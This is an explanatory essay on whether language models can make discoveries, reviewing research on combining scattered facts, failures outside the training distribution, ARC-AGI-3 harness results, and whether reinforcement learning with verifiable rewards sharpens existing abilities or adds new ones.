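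AlphaZero is good evidence that computation can produce knowledge that no person had. It is weaker evidence about science in general, because the rules of chess are complete and fit on a page.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Medicine has no such rulebook, but its published findings may still jointly support conclusions that nobody has drawn because nobody has read those findings together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge."

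Swanson's example joined two groups of articles. Twenty-five articles supported the claim that dietary fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. Another 34 dealt with how such changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten in the cold. No citations connected the two groups. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed before.

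The inference is easy once someone reads both groups of articles together, but it is hard to know which groups to pair. If medicine had 10,000 topics, there would be about 50 million pairs. Most would lead nowhere, and no specialist would check them all.

A language model has been trained on far more of this literature than Swanson could have read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two known symptoms pointed to a cure. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections, but people hadn't asked for them. By 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported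 that he had received no good answers to his question.

In *ai daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposed that models spend time looking for connections that no user has asked about. He expected this to be expensive, so its main use might be producing training data for cheaper models. Goedecke questioned the contrast between models and people, arguing that human ideas also come from combining things a person has read or experienced. He added that a base model's rambling could plausibly include an occasional good idea. That may be true, but the idea is useless until someone recognizes it, so the model still needs a verifier.

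A more mechanical answer is that a model stores facts separately in its weights and can combine two of them only if it recalls both in the same stretch of text. If so, training on both groups of articles would not be enough, because something would also have to prompt the model to recall the facts about fish oil while it was working on Raynaud's syndrome.

Patel's premise is now out of date in mathematics, where models have found new results such as the unit distance counterexample. Unlike Swanson, though, the model did not have to notice that there was a question, because Erdős had already posed it.

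### Facts scattered across training documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine scattered facts during training without being prompted to. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about five places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the approximate distance or the direction from one of the places to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. Identifying a place required combining many statements.

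The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there. The model had to answer without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It still did consistently better than the baseline, and could identify City 50337 as Paris. In other tasks, models trained only on individual coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition and compute its inverse.

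To check whether the models were only working this out when asked, the team put up to 200 of the same examples into the prompt of a copy that had not had the additional training, again without letting it reason in writing. The copy did worse on every task and essentially failed on three of the five, which suggests that the inference took place during that training. The comparison favors training somewhat, because the trained models saw thousands of examples and the team made no special effort to improve the prompts.

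The models were also unreliable and never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both. Both models are several generations old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

These inferences were modest. GPT-3.5's training data already contained a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to connect a new label to that city. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits had not learned a law of gravity beforehand, and it failed to infer one from the orbits. Matching evidence to a known idea may be much easier for a model than forming a new one, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

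The later experiments by Abreu and colleagues and by Uzunoglu and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that written reasoning makes up for some of the unreliability. In both cases, the extra text gave the model more computation for using what it had already learned, but added no outside information.

### Facts that someone has to measure

A model that has seen many flips of a coin can learn that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If a second coin's bias is unrelated to anything in the data, the model can only guess it, however long it reasons. The mutual information I(X; D) between the second coin's bias X and the data D is zero, so by the data processing inequality I(X; Z) is also zero, where Z is what the model derives from D. The second coin's bias is a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been different and no axiom or known law fixes it.

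Reasoning can recover some facts that nobody has measured. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Nobody had knowingly observed Neptune before then, but the records of Uranus contained information about it. A model with enough computation might recover many such facts that people have missed, provided they left some trace in the records available to it.

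Most scientific questions fall between the cases of Neptune and the unflipped coin. The articles Swanson read made it plausible that fish oil would help people with Raynaud's syndrome, but doctors had to give it to patients to find out whether it did. The trial in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) randomly assigned 32 people to take fish oil or an olive oil placebo. According to Swanson, the researchers concluded that fish oil may help such patients tolerate cold and may delay the tightening of their blood vessels. Laboratory science is the extreme case, because a model can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them.

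## Where do models fail on tasks unlike their training data?

The limits described so far apply to any learner, but many skeptics believe that language models also have a weakness of their own. They think models match a new problem to similar ones in their training data and reuse the pattern, so they fail when a problem requires the same rule in an unfamiliar form.

A model that had learned the school method for multiplication could multiply numbers of any length. One that had only stored fragments of worked calculations could combine them to solve problems of familiar sizes, but would lack the fragments needed for longer numbers. Because both models could solve familiar problems, skeptics change something that doesn't affect the rule, such as the length of the numbers, and see whether accuracy falls.

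More than twenty years ago, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that the neural networks of the time could not extend a rule beyond the range of their training examples. More recent skeptics make more specific predictions. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) predicts that errors will build up until long chains of reasoning almost always fail. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) predicts that even very large models will have trouble using stored facts unless they write them down first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that success will depend on how far a question is from the training data, not on the model's design or size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even models trained specifically to reason may face a fundamental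 barrier as problems grow.

### Long multiplication

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell toward zero as the problems grew.

The models might have failed because their training included too few multiplication problems, so the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million of them, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. It then solved new problems of those sizes almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. It still failed on larger problems when the team trained it to write out every step, or repeated the same training problems about 60 times at a cost of $50,000.

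The team looked for signs of pattern matching by breaking each calculation into its intermediate steps. The sequences of steps behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one mistake, so it can't have derived those answers from the working alone.

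Dziri and colleagues also prove a bound on long calculations. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong, and c the highest probability that a step happens to put a mistaken calculation right. A calculation is correct after n steps if it was correct after n − 1 and the next step succeeded, or if it was wrong and luck repaired it. The probability that it is correct, s(n), therefore satisfies

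s(n) ≤ (1 − ε) × s(n−1) + c × (1 − s(n−1)).

As n grows, this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε). If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the chance that the calculation is correct is at most 37% after 100 steps and at most about 1% after 1,000.

The theorem is correct, but c is small only if nobody checks the work. If a model, or the harness around it, repaired half of all mistakes at the next step, the bound would approach 0.5/0.51, or 98%.

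Another option is to make ε smaller, as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did with the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. The researchers gave each move to separate agents, which voted until one answer was k votes ahead. They also discarded responses that showed signs of trouble. The system completed more than a million moves without a mistake.

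Voting can achieve this even when single answers are fairly unreliable. Suppose votes are independent, each is right 99% of the time, and all the wrong votes agree. The right move then wins with probability 1/(1 + (0.01/0.99)^k). With k = 4, about one move in 100 million goes wrong, and the system finishes the puzzle about 99% of the time. But the researchers had divided the task into single moves in advance, and nobody can do that for a problem whose solution is unknown.

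The multiplication results themselves are now out of date, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 came before the reinforcement learning that trained later models to reason at length and check their own work.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. They trained small models on all the biographies, then on questions about up to half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

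The models could state almost everyone's birth date. But after 10,000 examples, they were right only 76% of the time when they had to say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month without first naming the month. Guessing would give 50%. In a harder task, the models had to say which of two people had studied the "luckier" university subject, based on arbitrary luckiness scores for 100 subjects. After 50,000 examples, accuracy was 54%, barely above chance. It rose to 99.6% when the models first wrote down what each person had studied.

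Models did even worse at searching in reverse. Each biography began with the person's name, and when the researchers gave a model all six facts and asked for the name, its accuracy was close to zero. Larger models and more varied biographies didn't help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the name. The researchers blame the training objective, which teaches the model to predict the facts from the name but never the name from the facts. They found a similar gap in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8%.

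There are ways around this. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Developers can also rewrite training documents so that facts appear in both orders, or let the model search the documents. These tests ended in May 2024 with GPT-4 and Llama 3, so we can't tell from them how much current training has reduced the problem.

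The weakness matters for discoveries like Swanson's. Someone looking for a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome starts with an effect, such as thinner blood, and needs a substance that produces it. If the articles a model trained on always name fish oil before its effects, the model has to recall the link in the opposite order from the one it learned. A model that can search the articles does not have this problem.

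### Two operations on the alphabet

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The tasks used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string, a simple version of the chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer.

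The most informative test used a new combination of familiar operations. The training data included the letter change applied twice, and the letter change and the shift applied in either order, but never the shift applied twice. The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had seen, but their full response was right only 0.01% of the time on the double shift. They wrote the correct intermediate steps and then gave the wrong answer.

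In another test, the models saw the operations in only one order during training and had to apply them in the other. They got every final answer right but every chain of thought wrong. The order doesn't affect the final string, so a model could carry out the steps in the order it had learned and still get the right answer. This is good evidence that the models were reproducing a learned sequence rather than following the instruction.

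The models also scored zero when the test included an operation absent from training. This result is less informative, because a model trained from scratch had no other way to learn what that operation does.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where loss is a measure of error, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is only an upper limit on error. If no test question could have occurred in training, Δ is 1, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 2B, which is already more than the worst possible result. A model that failed every question would satisfy the bound, but so would one that answered them all correctly. The case against generalization therefore rests on the experiments.

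How far those experiments apply to frontier models is disputed. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and their training data contained only these strings. The team found similar failures after training two ordinary language models further, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so small size is a less likely explanation. But these models also had to learn the task from a narrow set of examples, while a user of a frontier model can describe both operations in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test large proprietary models.

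The models quickly learned the unseen combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what the new combination required. Either way, a frontier model's trillions of training tokens are much more likely to include the few examples it needs.

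### Puzzles of growing size

Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, tested reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could increase, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

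In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing, which would fit the pattern-matching view. But the puzzles also differ in other ways. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, so a long solution doesn't make it hard.

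Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, also found a serious error in the original study, which had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Lawsen also estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy, though in too few trials for firm statistics.

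In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and those with more than 12 disks, but defended their main conclusion. With eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255, long before the models ran out of space. They also argued that writing a program proves little, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This objection is reasonable, but if the models already know the method, they are failing at carrying it out by hand for hundreds of moves, which people also find difficult.

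Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew, as the skeptics would expect, because a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. A constant rate could produce a similar collapse, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got 99% of its moves right would solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time and with ten disks almost never. But if the first mistake typically comes around move 40, a constant error rate would be about 2.5%. At that rate, Claude would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but it almost always finished them.

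Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so answer length was no longer a problem, but the model still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. So the output limit does not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results, and a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

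Tools can also help models apply a learned procedure to larger problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave state-space models a tool for searching the text they had already read or written. Unlike transformers, these models summarize earlier text in a memory of fixed size. After training on graphs with up to 10 nodes, they could solve the same problem on graphs with 1,000. A model that fails on longer problems may therefore have learned the procedure but lack a reliable place to store its intermediate steps.

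### Newer models and unfamiliar tasks

More recent tests still show this weakness. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five frontier models 80 programming problems in languages designed as curiosities, such as Brainfuck and Whitespace. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript but only 0–11% in the unusual languages. Public code in these languages is at least 340 times rarer than public Python code, so the gap fits the skeptics' prediction. But the languages' designers also made them hard to use, and an experienced Python programmer would struggle with them too. Testing models on a made-up language with commands as convenient as Python's would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

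*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six fell well short of a perfect score. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine what happens. These questions have no single correct answer, so a low score is harder to interpret than a wrong move in a puzzle.

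The type of training also matters. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories about what people believe and want, then reversed the right answer by changing a word, such as "like" to "dislike". In two comparisons, accuracy fell by 17% and 14% for models trained on example answers, but only by 8% and 5% for models trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the errors made by the reinforcement learning models came from edits that had made the right answer unclear. Reinforcement learning made models less dependent on surface cues here, but whether it adds new abilities is a separate question.

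### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests aim to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not practiced. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions the system needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set the human standard by having about 500 members of the public play the games.

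People have solved every game in the ARC-AGI-3 test. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and between actions Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. The scores also depended on how much reasoning Astra was set to do:

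| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued for such a harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, because the score penalizes extra actions and not everyone finished every game.

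OpenAI says Astra has reached the test's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. It also criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement.

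But the 99.9% also reflects Astra's own ability, because the adapter preserves what the model has already worked out and doesn't supply the rules or choose moves. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, while the standard score is better for comparing it with other developers' models. ARC Prize now publishes both. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, which it expects to succeed on the standard harness.

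ARC Prize had also predicted that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. At maximum effort on the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Random trial and error would not be this efficient. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models fail at even moderate distances from their training data, unless the games were closer to that data than they seemed. They might have been, since developers had six months between the test's release and Astra's, 25 sample games are public, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar ones. Outsiders can't check this. But if we judge whether a task is familiar by whether a model succeeds at it, no result could count against the pattern-matching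 view. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that a fair test needs tasks whose distance from the training data varies systematically. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide that. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so success on them is weaker evidence about research, where the goal may be unclear.

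## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or sharpen old ones?

Current models differ from GPT-3 and GPT-4 mainly in their use of a later training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this method to a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues. Some researchers think RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it, while others think it only makes the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally, which they call *sharpening*.

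### How the training works

Suppose that one of the training problems is an integral with a known answer. The model writes a group of solutions, say eight. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a reward r of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each solution against the rest of its group:

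score = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

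Every token in a solution gets the same score. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the reward therefore doesn't directly show which steps helped. A solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

### Problems that the model never solves

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.) A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a lot to learn from it, but it will produce a correct solution in less than 1% of groups of eight, so it would learn from that problem only about once in 125 groups.

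AlphaZero did not have this difficulty because it played an opponent of its own strength, so it won some games and lost others at every stage. A fixed set of mathematical problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so developers have to choose problems that the model solves sometimes. The idea of a curriculum is that practice on these problems may bring harder ones within reach, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

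Another way around the problem is to give partial credit for correct steps. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 0.16% of the time, and only about 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a complete solution. But 83% of groups contain at least one attempt with a correct first step, so a verifier that rewarded single steps would give the model something to learn from almost at once. Such a verifier is hard to build outside formal mathematics, and a model may learn to collect the partial rewards without getting closer to a solution. *Composition-RL* (2026) gets some of the benefit without checking steps. It joins two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. A correct final answer is then also evidence that the intermediate answer was right.

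In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 solutions per problem to find the limits of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, another model supplied solutions to 20 problems near those limits, and the smaller model trained on these solutions before going through reinforcement learning. On three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 test problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts before the training. Afterwards, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 others that they had solved before.

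The main comparison doesn't include a model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the solutions or the reinforcement learning extended the limits. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One model had already learned to reason from solutions by DeepSeek's R1, yet it got only 15% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, right on the first attempt. If the test cut off its answers or failed to read them, some of the gain may come from shorter or better-formatted answers. The teacher's solutions also wouldn't be available for an open problem, because no teacher knows how to solve it.

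### The base model overtakes

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on six benchmarks, ranging from school exercises to olympiad problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images, but those models had some further training before reinforcement learning began.

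The models trained with reinforcement learning were better on the first attempt, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the base models eventually passed them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

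Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. For example, a model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5% before training, then solve A in 90% and B in 0.1% afterward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 7.5% | 45% |
| Problem A, 100 attempts | over 99.9% | 100% |
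| Problem B, 100 attempts | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| Average pass@100 | 99.7% | 54.8% |

The curves cross at ten attempts. The model might get worse at problem B in this way if A can be solved with algebra but B needs a diagram. Each success on A makes the model more likely to start with algebra on any problem. Two-thirds of the groups of eight attempts at B contain no correct solution, so training often does nothing to preserve the model's use of diagrams.

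In one experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training and tested it on competition problems that it had not practiced, as well as on MATH500:

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
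| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The paper states that base models overtake RL-trained models on all benchmarks, but these figures are more mixed. After 150 steps, pass@256 on MATH500 was slightly higher than before training, as it was with all six algorithms the team compared. The narrowing became clear only as training continued.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was higher than its base model's at every k. They concluded that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, but that current reinforcement learning only draws on those the model already has. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

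### Longer training

In 2025, a team that included Nvidia researchers tried longer training in a project called ProRL. During long training, a model's solutions tend to become similar, which leaves the algorithm few distinct solutions to choose between. ProRL therefore penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with the current version. It also skipped groups of solutions that were all right or all wrong. The team reported that the trained model beat the starting model even on tasks where the starting model failed at every number of attempts tested.

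In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of them had worked on ProRL, though the results were mostly unfavorable to it. The starting model often wrote answers in a form the verifier couldn't read, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL's model, which had been trained on the same collection of puzzles, usually got the form right. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats.

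With more attempts, the starting model caught up with ProRL's model on most of the puzzles shown. On a hard version of graph coloring, where neighboring points must have different colors, ProRL's model solved 96% of the questions on the first attempt, and the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the starting model moved ahead, solving 40% of the questions after 1,024 attempts, compared with 30% for ProRL's model. ProRL's model kept its lead on three tasks up to the largest number of attempts shown, but the starting model improved on those too as its attempts increased.

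Across all 3,404 questions, both mathematical and non-mathematical, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance affects which rare successes appear in a sample, but by itself it should produce about as many gains as losses.

The comparison is still weak evidence about what pretraining provides. ProRL's starting model was not a base model, because it had already trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. When the starting model catches up with ProRL's model, it may be using skills that R1 learned through reinforcement learning.

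The losses do not seem to be an unavoidable result of further training. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one base model on the same problems, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning copy did better on first attempts (41% against 36% for the imitating copy). After 256 attempts, the imitating copy had solved 67% of the problems, the base model 63% and the reinforcement-learning copy 55%.

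### Combining skills

Benchmarks can't show which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning, so some researchers build tasks in which they control what the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models predict how functions would change a string of letters. They report that models which knew the separate functions learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of another, and the researchers count this as a new skill.

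*OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer in mathematics. Models that mastered two skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that required both. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that required a different strategy from the one they had practiced.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters arithmetic problems in which new symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. In some, the model had to carry out a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Both kinds could be solved by working forward or backward through the operations, but working forward was easier for the first kind and working backward was easier for the second.

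Before the reinforcement learning, the team trained copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, always for problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps then had very different effects:

| Solutions seen earlier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
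| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The copy trained on both kinds quickly learned which to use for which problem. The other two never learned the missing method. The backward copy did get better at its own method, going from 39% to 96% on problems suited to working backward, but it improved this much only when the practice problems were longer than those it had already trained on.

The team also tested problems made of several linked parts. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts if the earlier examples included some with two. Without those two-part examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks, and models may need only a little exposure to combining parts before reinforcement learning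 can build on it. A frontier model has seen many examples of people combining methods, so a complete lack of such examples may be rare in practice.

### What a success at large k is worth

All of these comparisons at large k depend on what counts as a success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. Language models do not guess evenly, but a model whose answers vary more will get more right by luck, and reinforcement learning makes answers vary less. Some of the base models' advantage could therefore be luck.

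Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems easy to guess, the figures were five of six and four of six. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes every test. So lucky guesses probably do not explain the crossing, at least up to about a thousand attempts. The AIME samples are tiny, though, and nobody has checked the successful solutions at 8,192 attempts this way.

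A stricter measure counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. According to *Learning from Less* (2026), Wen and colleagues introduced such a measure in 2025 and used it to conclude that reinforcement learning does expand reasoning ability. The reasoning has to be judged, though, and errors in judging it could affect the results when correct solutions are rare.

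A genuine success can also be too rare to be useful. ProRL's starting model wrote about 10,400 tokens per solution on mathematical benchmarks. If it solved some problem once in a million attempts, it would need about 10 billion tokens on average to produce one correct solution, and someone would have to pick that solution out. If training raised the success rate to one in 100, a correct solution would take about 650,000 tokens on average, given the 6,500 tokens per solution that ProRL's trained model averaged. Pass@k at ten million attempts would be almost the same before and after training, even though reasoning strength would have grown ten-thousandfold.

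### Telling sharpening from learning

Asking whether the base model *could* have produced a solution doesn't settle the matter, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Wu and colleagues write the usual aim of training as a high average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If training met this aim perfectly, it would multiply the probability of every correct solution by the same factor before rescaling the total to 100%. The odds of success would then be

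odds after = c × odds before,

where c is larger when the penalty is weaker. With c = 1,000, a success rate of one in 100 becomes 91%, and one in a million becomes about one in 1,000. This ideal form of sharpening never makes a problem harder. The losses that Yue and Wu found must come from the way real training departs from it, with few samples per problem and one set of weights for all problems.

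A higher success rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned a new ability. The test problems should be absent from the training, and the starting model should get clear instructions about the form of the answer and enough attempts to show whether its success rate is very low. If it fails all of 16,384 attempts, for instance, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.02%. If the trained model then succeeds often, by sound reasoning and with a method that the starting model never used, the change is hard to describe as sharpening. ProRL's three remaining tasks don't meet this standard, because the starting model sometimes solved them and ProRL's model had practiced on puzzles from the same collection.

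Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a one-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of its training. They planted mistakes in solutions and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did no better at the last stage than at the first, which they take as evidence of sharpening. But the model's first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but ideal sharpening would raise it too, so this doesn't distinguish sharpening from learning.

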